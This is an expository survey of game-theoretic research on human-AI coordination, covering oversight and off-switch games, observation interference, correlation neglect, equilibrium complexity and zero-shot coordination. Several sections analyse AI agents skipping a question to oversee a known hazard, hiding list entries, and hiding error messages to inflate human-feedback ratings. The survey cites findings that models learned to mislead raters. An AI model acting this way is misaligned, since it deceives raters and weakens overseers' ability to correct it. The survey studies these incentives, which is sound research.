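A human model describes how people behaved with the partners they had when they were recorded. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with other people, then paired new participants with AI agents. They noticed that participants learned the agents' habits during a game, such as keeping out of the way of an agent that stuck to a particular route to the counter. The agent trained with the human model could not make use of this learning, because its simulated partner never learned.

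*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that people's behaviour in Overcooked changed over repeated games. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy. Teams of a person and an AI agent kept the same score, but the division of work shifted, and people tended to deliver the soups and leave the onions to the agent. A model of people's behaviour in the early games could therefore become outdated even if the score didn't change.

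A fixed model can also make its own prediction come true. Suppose, in records from Working/Broken, the human player attends 30 per cent of the time. That is too rarely for asking to be worthwhile, so the AI agent acts alone. The human player sees that attending achieves nothing and stops. New records then seem to confirm that the agent was right to act, and the pair settle at a value of 20 when they could have had 30.

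Suppose instead that, at each step in Working, there is a 20 per cent chance that the human player works out what the agent is doing and matches it from then on. An agent that always asks can then expect about 20.0, and one that always acts about 17.0, which reverses their ranking. The human player starts out behaving the same way in both calculations, which differ only in whether the model allows for learning.

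Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new data with the current agent and retraining the human model. This keeps the model up to date, but it also makes the problem a game again, because the agent plays a best response to the person, the person adjusts to the agent, and the agent trains again. If the process settles and the person has also found a best response, the result is a Nash equilibrium by definition. Which one depends on where the process started, as the example shows.

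Researchers who favour prediction can reply that a changing person still fits into a one-player problem. The modeller adds what the person has learned so far, x, to the state and specifies a rule for how x changes. The agent then solves an MDP with states (s, x), or a POMDP if it can't observe x. Nikolaidis and colleagues did this without assuming that the person would reach an equilibrium. Their model is also a Stackelberg game, with a human follower who only partly knows the payoffs. The two descriptions are compatible as long as the rule for how x changes is fixed.

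That condition fails when people start to act on how the agent will interpret them. A user who exaggerates a preference to get a funnier email is choosing their behaviour for its effect on the agent's beliefs, not just learning the agent's habits, so a model of the user has to include the user's model of the agent. The modeller can either stop this reasoning at a fixed level or return to looking for an equilibrium, in which both sides' expectations are correct.

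The person can also be given better predictions of the AI agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, left the agent unchanged and trained a separate program to predict its next few moves. The human player saw these predictions as arrows on the screen. Teams performed better with the predictions, whether the agent was a self-play agent or an FCP agent. Much of the difficulty people have with self-play agents may therefore come from not knowing what the agents are about to do.

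In most Overcooked trials, each person plays with each agent for only a few minutes, and a pool of fixed partners can cover most of what people do in that time. Someone who uses the same assistant every day for months has far more opportunity to change, and the trials provide little evidence about how quickly a human model would then become outdated.

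## What each side knows and the other does not

An AI agent can predict a person's choices accurately and still get a poor result, because the person may lack facts that the agent has. For example, a warehouse robot might fetch items from loaded shelves while a human operator can stop it. The robot may not know how the operator weighs speed against safety, and the operator may not know what the robot's sensors have detected. Some facts may be hidden from both, such as whether someone is about to walk into the aisle. The robot and operator may also start with different estimates of how often shelves fail, so the same evidence can lead them to different conclusions.

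Models often merge these four gaps, although closing one need not close another. In an assistance game, the AI agent learns what the person wants, but a robot can learn the operator's preferences perfectly without telling the operator anything about the shelf. In the email example from Immorlica and colleagues, the user knows what they would like and the agent knows which emails it can write, but neither has the other's information. A Dec-POMDP can represent hidden preferences, private observations and facts that nobody sees, but it has a single prior. Modelling players who start from different estimates therefore requires something like the intervention game, in which each player calculates with its own probabilities.

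### A hazard that only the robot can see

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives each player a private type. The human's type is their preferences, and the AI agent's type is the quality of the action it proposes. As in the Oversight Game, the agent chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Both players receive the same reward.

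In Tong's example, the robot proposes a fast grasp from the top shelf. Its cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The operator's preferences and the chances of each outcome are:

| Outcome | Worth to the operator | Chance if hazardous | Chance if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item falls | −700 | 20% | 0% |
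| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick 30 per cent faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

A hazardous grasp is therefore worth −840 on average and a safe one +430. Stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator puts the probability of a hazard at 0.30 and so expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

from letting the robot continue. If the operator treats a question from the robot as routine, they will let it continue even when it asks. A question costs both players 100 in lost time, while overseeing costs nothing. Since the robot expects no correction, asking would only lose it 100, so it goes ahead with a grasp that it knows to be dangerous.

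The operator would intervene only if the expected value of the grasp were negative. With q for the operator's probability of a hazard, this requires

430(1 − q) − 840q < 0,

or q > 430/1,270, which is about 0.34. The operator's 0.30 is just below this threshold. In a slightly more dangerous warehouse, with q at 0.35, the operator would stop the robot whenever it asked, and the robot would ask whenever it saw a hazard. The average result for this operator would be 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5, about five times as good as in the safer warehouse.

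### When a question counts as a warning

The operator mistakenly ignores the information in the robot's question. If both players understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a question raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and the operator stops the grasp.

The robot still has to decide whether asking is worthwhile, because it doesn't know the operator's preferences. Tong allows for a second type of operator, for whom the grasp is never worth less than stopping, even when the robot has found a hazard. Let b be the robot's probability that it is working with the operator who would stop it. Asking always costs 100 and saves 840 with probability b, so it pays if

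840b > 100,

or b > 0.12. The operator's estimate q does not appear in this condition. The robot asks only when there is a hazard, so the frequency of hazards affects how often it asks but not whether asking is worthwhile.

In the example b is 0.5, and the average gain per proposed grasp over never asking is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

This average covers two types of operator. The type who would stop the robot goes from 49 to 271, while the other loses 30 because the questions waste time. In a parallel case from Tong, a coding agent finds a hidden bug that its proposed change would expose, while the chief executive supervising it can't read the code.

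Even far-sighted players can stay in the bad outcome, because never asking and always trusting is a Nash equilibrium, as it is in the Oversight Game with full information. Tong proposes an interface that makes questions credible or keeps them rare enough to be informative. If the robot asked about every grasp, its questions would carry no information, so the operator would go back to expecting +49 and every question would waste 100.

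### Learning from accidents or from questions

Tong also considers what happens when the robot repeats the same proposal and the hazard persists. The operator can learn by watching the results, and in the warehouse a single hazardous grasp is enough. A toppled stack or a fallen item proves that there is a hazard. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a hazard as without one, so it raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 0.46, above the threshold of 0.34. But learning this way costs 840 on average.

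Learning takes longer when the outcomes are ambiguous. Tong measures the distance from the operator's starting estimate q to the threshold q* in log odds:

L = ln(q* / (1 − q*)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

Each hazardous grasp moves the operator's log odds by η on average, where η is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well observations distinguish two possibilities. If a single outcome can raise the log odds by at most M, the expected number of hazardous grasps before the operator starts overseeing is between L/η and (L + M)/η.

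Suppose a grasp is worth −11,000 if it causes a fault and 1,700 if it doesn't. Faults occur in 20 per cent of hazardous grasps and 10 per cent of safe ones. A hazardous grasp is still worth −840 on average and a safe one +430, so the threshold is unchanged. But L is now about 0.18, η about 0.044 and M about 0.69, and the operator needs between 4 and 20 hazardous grasps on average.

The robot can speed this up by asking even though the operator will ignore the question at first. Tong assumes that the operator decides whether to oversee before seeing the robot's choice and learns from the question only afterwards. The first hazardous grasp therefore goes ahead, but from the next round onward the operator stops the robot. The robot pays 100 in every round, starting now, and saves 840 with probability b in every round, starting with the next. Compared with never asking, this is worthwhile if

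γ × 840b > 100.

With a discount factor of 0.9, b must exceed about 0.13, compared with 0.12 when the operator responds at once. Tong does not compare asking that carries a penalty with letting the operator learn from accidents, and leaves open how best to combine the two.

The model is a contextual bandit, a repeated decision problem in which each round's situation does not depend on earlier actions. Only the players' beliefs carry over. A toppled stack carries a penalty of 1,000, but the shelves are standing again in the next round, and stopping the robot lasts for one round. This makes learning from accidents seem less harmful than it would be in a real warehouse, where the first collapse might block the aisle for a day or injure someone. Tong accepts this limitation to get exact thresholds. If the state could change, a question would affect the next state, the players' beliefs and their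 later chances to correct a mistake at once. Finding the corresponding result for that case is an open problem.

### An AI agent that is right not to ask

The robot's failure to ask makes both players worse off, but an AI agent can also have a good reason not to ask. In the basic off-switch game, a rational human player knows what the action is worth, so deferring never does harm. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. The players still share a payoff, the human player is rational, and asking doesn't reduce the payoff.

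In their main example, someone wants to delete some files and the AI agent has obtained code for the job. The code works with either the old or the new version of the operating system. The agent knows which kind of code it has, and the person knows which system they have. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| Person's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
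|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing from being asked. Someone with the old version expects −1 and refuses, while someone with the new version expects +2 and approves. The average payoff is 1. The agent does better by running code for the old version at once and asking only about code for the new version. The old code is worth 1 on average and turns up half the time. The new code runs only when the person has the new version, a quarter of the time, and is then worth 5. The total is

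0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.75.

This is the only optimal joint policy. It works because the person can tell from the question which code the agent has. If the agent also asked about the old code, the person could no longer distinguish the two cases.

Garber and colleagues prove that when one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can decide alone. The agent can therefore always ask if it knows nothing beyond what the person knows, and never has to ask if it knows everything the person knows. Giving the person more information can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the whole number, the agent runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less.

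### How an extra message can reduce deference

If the AI agent can send enough different messages to convey everything it has seen, it has no reason to act alone, and some optimal joint policy has it always ask. In the file example, two messages, "old code" and "new code", are enough, and they raise the payoff from 1.75 to 2. When there are too few messages to convey everything, adding one can make the agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, one extra message turns an agent that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

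A game with three kinds of code and three systems illustrates how this can happen. All nine combinations are equally likely:

| Person's system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +6 | −3 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 | +6 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

An agent that can't send messages should always ask. People with systems 1 and 2 approve, people with system 3 refuse, and the average payoff is 10/9. With two messages, the agent can distinguish Y from Z, so that Y runs only on system 1 and Z only on system 2, but code X has no message of its own. If the agent asks about X using the message for Y, people with system 2 refuse code that would have helped them. Running X without asking loses only 1 on system 3, so the agent does that, and the average payoff is 15/9, compared with 14/9 for the best policy that always asks. With a third message for X, the agent goes back to always asking, and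 the average payoff rises to 16/9.

Garber and colleagues also prove that more messages never lower the best achievable payoff. So how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it serves a person who shares its goal. But an agent with a different goal may also act without asking, and a person who can't see what the agent has seen may be unable to tell the two agents apart. A designer who doubts that the payoffs match could require the agent to ask every time. In the file example, this requirement lowers the payoff by 0.75 if the agent is silent, but not at all if it can report which code it has.

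### An AI agent that hides part of a list

An AI agent can also influence a decision by changing what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which each player may see only part of the state, and ask whether an agent that shares the person's reward would ever withhold information. They say an action interferes with observations if another action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first.

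The simplest example concerns CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics cards. A person asks for a list of available versions. Only some of them work with the person's other software, and only the agent knows which. The agent can remove entries from the list but can't send a message. The person then installs one version, and both players receive 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If the list has six versions and two of them work, someone choosing at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the agent removes the other four, the person always succeeds. In every optimal joint policy for this game, the agent hides entries, and the person can take the list at face value.

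An agent can help a person by removing incompatible versions from the list the person sees. Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the standard result that extra information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. Removing an entry, taken by itself, destroys information, but a person who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions learns from the shortened list which ones work. The paper proves that every such game has an optimal joint policy that does not interfere with the person's information at the level of the whole policy.

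If the agent can send messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything, because it can show the full list and point out the versions that work. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people can misunderstand them. But someone who doesn't know the list is filtered will draw false conclusions when they use it for another purpose, such as checking whether a particular version exists.

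The agent can have two other motives for interfering. The first is to find out what the person prefers. Someone choosing between two computers without graphics processors reveals nothing about whether they want one. If the agent makes one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor, the choice reveals this preference, which the agent can use later. The agent would not have this motive if the person could state the preference.

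The agent may also show the person less information to make a choice easier. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better, so the person values the better one at its average, 4. Someone whose choices follow a quantal response picks the worse option more often when the two values seem close. With the amount of randomness in choices that Emmons and colleagues assume, the person gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

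Withholding information can also have a drawback within the game. In simulations by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose among products whose value depended partly on something only the person could see and partly on something the agent might see. Hiding a product conveyed the agent's knowledge but prevented the person from using their own. The more the agent privately knew, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

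### Feedback from someone who sees part of the work

An AI agent whose payoff comes from human ratings can gain by hiding information that the person needs. According to Emmons and colleagues, Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback can go wrong in two ways when the rater sees only part of what happened. The agent may make its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflating, or spend effort making good work visible, which they call overjustification.

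Their simplest example of the first problem is an agent that hides error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a rater gives 1 to a log that shows no errors and 0 to a log that shows one. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.5, while one that hides them averages 1, although its installations fail just as often.

Emmons and colleagues show how the incentive changes when the agent receives the person's actual reward. In their version, logging is off at first, and the agent can turn it on before trying the installation. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which yields +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment would yield −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation worked, and both players average 0.5. The optimal agent therefore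 turns logging on, which reveals its own failures.

Emmons and colleagues also cite two sets of experiments from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. The problem therefore occurs in practice as well as in theory. It is also harder to fix than the one in the CUDA example, because a message channel helps only if the agent has a reason to be truthful.

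### Different priors and evidence counted twice

Tong, Garber and colleagues, and Emmons and colleagues all assume a common prior. In Tong's warehouse, the two players do not need to agree on how often shelves fail if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because a question then makes the operator certain of the hazard from any starting estimate above zero. They do have to agree on what a question means. When questions carry no such meaning, a wrong estimate can lead to losses. If 40 per cent of grasps are hazardous and the operator believes 30 per cent are, the operator expects +49 from each grasp and gets −78. The robot's estimate of the operator's preferences also matters, since a robot that puts b at 0.10 stays silent even if the operator would respond to a question.

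People can also start from a correct prior and combine the evidence wrongly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI agent each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from only one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent. Flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent if they reach their judgements independently. But if both read the same X-ray and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will put the probability at 83.1 per cent instead of 6.5 per cent.

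This error is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues analyse it for a person who estimates an unknown quantity once, with the squared error as the loss. They measure information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision τ₀, the person's own information has precision τᴴ, and the AI agent's advice has precision τᴬ. A fraction λ of the evidence behind the advice is evidence that the person already has. Without advice, the expected loss is

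1 / (τ₀ + τᴴ).

With advice that the person treats as independent, it is

1/T + 2λτᴬ/T², where T = τ₀ + τᴴ + τᴬ.

The first term is what the loss would be if the advice really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two losses shows that advice helps only if

τᴬ > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τᴴ).

When less than half of the evidence overlaps, the right-hand side is negative and any advice helps, but weak advice does harm when more than half overlaps.

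If the prior and the person's own information each have precision 1, the loss without advice is 0.5. When the person ignores the overlap between the advice and their own information, advice with precision 0.5 raises the loss to 0.528 if the overlap is 80 per cent and lowers it to 0.432 if the overlap is 20 per cent. A person who allowed for the overlap would gain in both cases, though with 80 per cent overlap the loss would fall only to 0.493.

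Stronger advice can make up for the penalty, but by then the AI agent may do better without the person. With these precisions, the person with advice never outperforms both the person alone and the agent alone if the overlap is above 75 per cent. Amin and colleagues conclude that better AI will eventually make the agent alone the best choice if people keep neglecting correlation. That conclusion depends on the error staying the same, and their model has no repeated play, in which a person could notice that the advice tends to repeat what they already know.

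Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made diagnoses worse under some conditions. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that separate new information from information the person already has. In Tong's terms, the person needs to know what the agent has seen as well as what it has concluded.

### Exchanging private information in plain language

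Messages in these models are abstract symbols whose meaning both players already know. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) tests an AI agent that exchanges private information with people in ordinary English. The test uses a shared-control game based on the board game *Gnomes at Night*. Two players take turns moving one token through a 9 × 9 maze towards a treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls and can move the token only where those walls allow. Only one player sees the treasure, and both receive the same reward.

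Both players can see where the token is, but neither knows which moves the other can make. The agent starts by assuming that the person can make every move. It plans by simulating possible continuations, then sends the person a message proposing a next move. If the person replies that a wall is in the way, the agent records it and stops planning on that move from that position, so it gradually learns the person's side of the maze. If the person requests a move that the agent can't make, the agent explains that there is a wall.

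GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, converts each of the person's messages into one of nine labels: the five possible actions (including staying put), acceptance, refusal, a question or nothing. In a test on 286 excerpts from conversations between people, the model identified the intended label 74 per cent of the time. It was right only 53 per cent of the time when it had to predict the next move directly. This supports using the language model to interpret messages and the planner to choose moves.

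Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people, each of whom played five rounds with another person, with the communicating agent or with a version of the agent that couldn't send or receive messages. Teams with the communicating agent took significantly fewer turns than teams with the silent one (p < 0.05) and had the lower median in four of the five rounds. In the fifth, a wall blocked all direct access to the treasure on the person's side, and pairs of people did much better than either kind of mixed team. The researchers suspect that the route required planning several moves together, while the agent's messages dealt with only one move at a time.

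The agent also sent about 18 messages per round and its human partner about nine, while two people working together sent about seven each. The agent's record of the maze included some walls that did not exist, which may have been due to human mistakes or to the language model misreading messages. A newer language model would probably misread fewer messages, but the agent would still need a way to discuss longer plans.

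In the experiment, messages took time to write and read but carried no other penalty. Neither player had a reason to mislead the other, so a person could trust a message such as "there is a wall". The operator in the warehouse has less information, because the robot can only ask questions and the operator has to work out what they mean.

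## Finding an equilibrium and agreeing on which one

A question from the warehouse robot works as a warning only if the operator already treats it as one. The models so far yield pairs of policies that depend on each other in this way. Such a pair is useful only if someone can compute it or the players can learn it, and if both players end up using policies from the same pair.

### Planning for a team with private information

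*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), the conference version of a 2002 journal article, shows how much harder planning becomes when team members see different things. The problem is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given total over a given number of steps. For an MDP, a computer can decide this in polynomial time. For a POMDP the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more players it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. Exact methods for them most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

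*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that team members generally can't condense everything they have observed into probabilities over the hidden states, as a single decision-maker can. Each member therefore needs a rule for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations, two actions and ten decisions, there are 2,046 sequences, so one player has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits.

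The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to fill a grid with tiles when only certain types may be neighbours. In the game, each player privately sees one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it. The team loses 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. The players can be sure of avoiding the loss only if a valid tiling exists and both policies follow it. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the game takes 40 steps to reveal the two positions, one binary digit at a time, but each policy must specify a tile for 1,048,576 positions.

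This is a worst case, and shared work often has structure that makes the problem easier. A single planner can solve an assistance game as a POMDP because only the human player has private information and that information never changes. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete if neither player's actions affect the other's part of the state or observations, and the two observations together reveal the full state. This might describe a person and an AI agent drafting separate chapters of a report, but not two editing the same file.

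### Equilibria when the payoffs differ

If both players see the full state and share a payoff, the game reduces to an MDP in which one planner chooses both actions. With separate payoffs, the problem is hard even when nothing is hidden. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state is PPAD-hard, because it is already PPAD-hard in games with a single state.

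PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem involves an enormous network of one-way links, in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist. Nobody knows a method that is always much faster than following the path. Unlike the result for Dec-POMDPs, PPAD-hardness does not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible.

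Game theorists often avoid this difficulty by letting a device coordinate the players. At each state, the device draws a joint action and tells each player its part. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the device. For a joint policy π and every alternative policy π̃ⁱ of player i, the approximate version requires

Vⁱ(π̃ⁱ, other) − Vⁱ(π) ≤ ε,

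where the other player keeps following its recommendations. In one-shot games, linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard even with this relaxation if the device must use the same rule whenever the same state recurs. This is true with two players, a discount factor of one half and a fixed ε, when the condition must hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over starting states, hardness at a fixed ε depends on an unproven conjecture, though they prove hardness outright for an ε that shrinks as the number of states grows.

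The proof uses games in which the players take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state, so the device has nothing to correlate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds a circuit out of states. The probability of an action in one state serves as a signal, and the payoffs make the player in the next state respond to it as a logic gate would.

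Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether turn-taking makes the problem hard. They let one player control every transition while both affect the payoffs, as when an AI agent does all the work on a project and the person's choices only affect how much each benefits. Correlating the players' actions now matters, but the problem is still PPAD-complete. It becomes easy if the player who controls the transitions has no effect on the payoffs.

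Letting the rule depend on the step number removes the difficulty. A planner can solve the last step as a one-shot game, carry the values back to the step before, and continue to the start. Discounting makes distant steps negligible, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, about 46 steps are enough. A rule that repeats forever has no last step to start from and has to be consistent with itself. (Assuming that players are risk-averse is another way to make equilibria tractable, and comes up later.)

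Players who don't know the payoffs and transitions must also learn them. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of practice runs grows polynomially, in proportion to S³A / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³) apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the largest number of actions. For a game as small as Working/Broken, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that expression is 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Such a game probably needs far fewer runs than this, but an algorithm with a polynomial bound can still need too many for a person to take part in the training.

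### When the players can read the whole plan

A device that reveals its recommendations one state at a time can hide an unfavourable recommendation from a player until the state where it applies. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, instead study a mediator that draws complete policies before play begins and privately shows each player its own. They give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends self-driving cars their full routing policies before departure. Planning software that gives a person and an AI agent their instructions for the whole week would work in much the same way.

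In their example, one player can stop and take 1.25 or continue to a second stage. The second stage has two matching outcomes. One gives this player 2 and the other player 1, and the other reverses those payoffs. Mismatches give both players nothing. If the mediator picks each matching outcome half of the time, continuing is worth 1.5 on average, so the first player should continue. But if that player can read the second-stage recommendation before deciding, they will stop whenever it leads to the outcome that gives them 1. Working backwards from average values therefore produces a plan that the player won't follow.

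Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by restricting what the mediator may use in each state. Obeying must be worth the same to a player, up to a small tolerance, whichever action the mediator recommends, so reading ahead reveals nothing worth acting on. Always recommending the same matching outcome satisfies this condition. With S states, H steps, at most A actions and n players, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in a time of order

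S(AH/ε)^O(n),

ignoring a factor for the length of the numbers in the game's description. For one person and one AI agent this is polynomial. The algorithm needs a fixed number of steps, a fully visible state and a central planner that knows the whole game. If the mediator draws its recommendations for different states independently, the problem is PPAD-hard with many players, and also with three players at extremely high precision.

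### Learning to assist

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a person and an AI agent can learn to work together when they share a reward but start without a common language. In each of the game's T rounds, the human player sees a preference θₜ and acts, the AI agent sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference may change every round, but no physical state carries over. The AI agent also observes the reward afterwards, which the original assistance game does not allow. In practice it would need a substitute such as a rating, which has its own problems.

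The paper measures success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total with a share α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned in hindsight:

regret = α · max Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ).

The maximum is over all fixed joint policies, and both sums run over the T rounds. For α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), the paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best joint policy averages 0.9 per round, the players' average will eventually reach at least about 0.57.

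The average shortfall then shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code in which sequences of human actions stand for AI policies, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/T^(1/2), and halving it takes only four times as many rounds. The bounds also depend on the number of actions. With five actions per player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average shortfall falls below 1 after about 454,000 rounds without the code and about 2,500 with it. Rewards never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing before then. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

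The 63 per cent comes from how the algorithm handles the large number of joint policies. With ten preferences and five actions for each agent, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the AI agent may divide its response to each human action among several options. If the AI agent gives a weight of 1/k to a response that suits a certain preference for each of k human actions, the easier problem counts that preference as fully served. The AI agent must then choose one response to each action. If it draws the responses independently according to their weights, the probability that none of the k responses suits the preference is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is about 0.30 for three actions and approaches 1/e, or 0.37, as k grows, so the preference is still served at least 63 per cent of the time.

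No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best joint policy's reward in every assistance game unless RP = NP. In one such game, a person wants one of 100 articles and has five buttons. The AI agent answers each button with one of many prepared bundles, and both players receive 1 if the bundle contains the article. The best joint policy uses the five bundles that together cover the most articles. Finding them is the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learner that exceeded this limit in every assistance game could solve these coverage problems with high probability. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve in this way without ever wrongly answering yes, and few researchers expect it to equal NP. The limit also applies to a single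 planner who controls both players.

The guarantee requires the human player to run a prescribed algorithm. In each round, the human player feeds all past preferences into a central planning procedure, which returns a joint policy, and then follows the human half of that policy. The AI agent learns the other half from rewards, running a separate copy of a learning rule, such as fixed share, for each human action. The paper bounds total regret by the planner's own regret plus the regret the AI agent incurs while adapting to each change of plan, so the human player's policy must change rarely. A person who improvises, or who responds to the AI agent's last action, has no such guarantee. Software could run the procedure for the person, who would still have to report their preference every round.

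The preferences must also not react to past play. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the players earn 1 point when the AI agent identifies the preference. A fixed code that leaves out the rarest preference succeeds in at least two thirds of rounds. But because the players randomise separately, in each round there is at least one preference that the AI agent would identify with probability at most one half. If such a preference always comes next, the players average at most half a point per round, and their regret against the full optimum grows by at least a sixth of a point per round.

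In this small case one half still exceeds 63 per cent of two thirds, so the weaker guarantee could hold. With ten preferences and nine signals it can't, because 63 per cent of nine tenths is 0.57, which is more than one half. The proof assumes an adversary, and an ordinary user isn't one. But if a user tires of whatever the AI agent has just learned to provide, their preferences react to past play, and the theorem does not cover such preferences.

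### Where separate learners end up

Many systems let each player improve its own policy by trial and error instead of planning. In independent policy gradient, each player estimates how small changes in its action probabilities would affect its own value, then takes a small step in the direction that raises it. In a Markov potential game, every such step also raises the shared function Φ. Overman and Bayati cite a 2022 proof by Leonardos and colleagues that players learning this way reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

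The convergence proof does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In Working/Broken without the charge for attention, suppose the AI agent starts by asking half of the time and the human player by attending half of the time. Each gains by doing so more often, and they end at (ask, attend), worth 30. If both start at 30 per cent, each gains by doing so less often, and they end at (act, ignore), worth 20. No small change by either player leads from there to the better equilibrium. The Oversight Game's unsafe equilibrium, in which the AI agent always plays and the human player always trusts, can trap learners in the same way. If the human player is charged for attention in Working/Broken, the game no longer has a potential function, so convergence is not guaranteed, although learning may still converge.

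### Two halves of different conventions

Two agents that have each learned an optimal joint policy may still fail to coordinate with each other. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they work together the first time they meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid collisions. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

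*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their training partner. With a separately trained agent, they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The nine levers differ only in their labels, which the strangers do not share, so the sensible choice is the tenth lever.

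Other-play finds that choice by training an agent with a scrambled version of its partner. Self-play maximises V(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the policies of the two partners. Other-play maximises

E[ V(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. Relabelling turns a partner who pulls one particular 1-point lever into one who pulls any of the nine, while the 0.9 lever has nothing to swap with. In the experiment of Hu and colleagues, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. They also did better than self-play agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with separately trained programs and, in preliminary tests, with people. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same choice of lever by restricting agents to policies that treat interchangeable levers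 alike.

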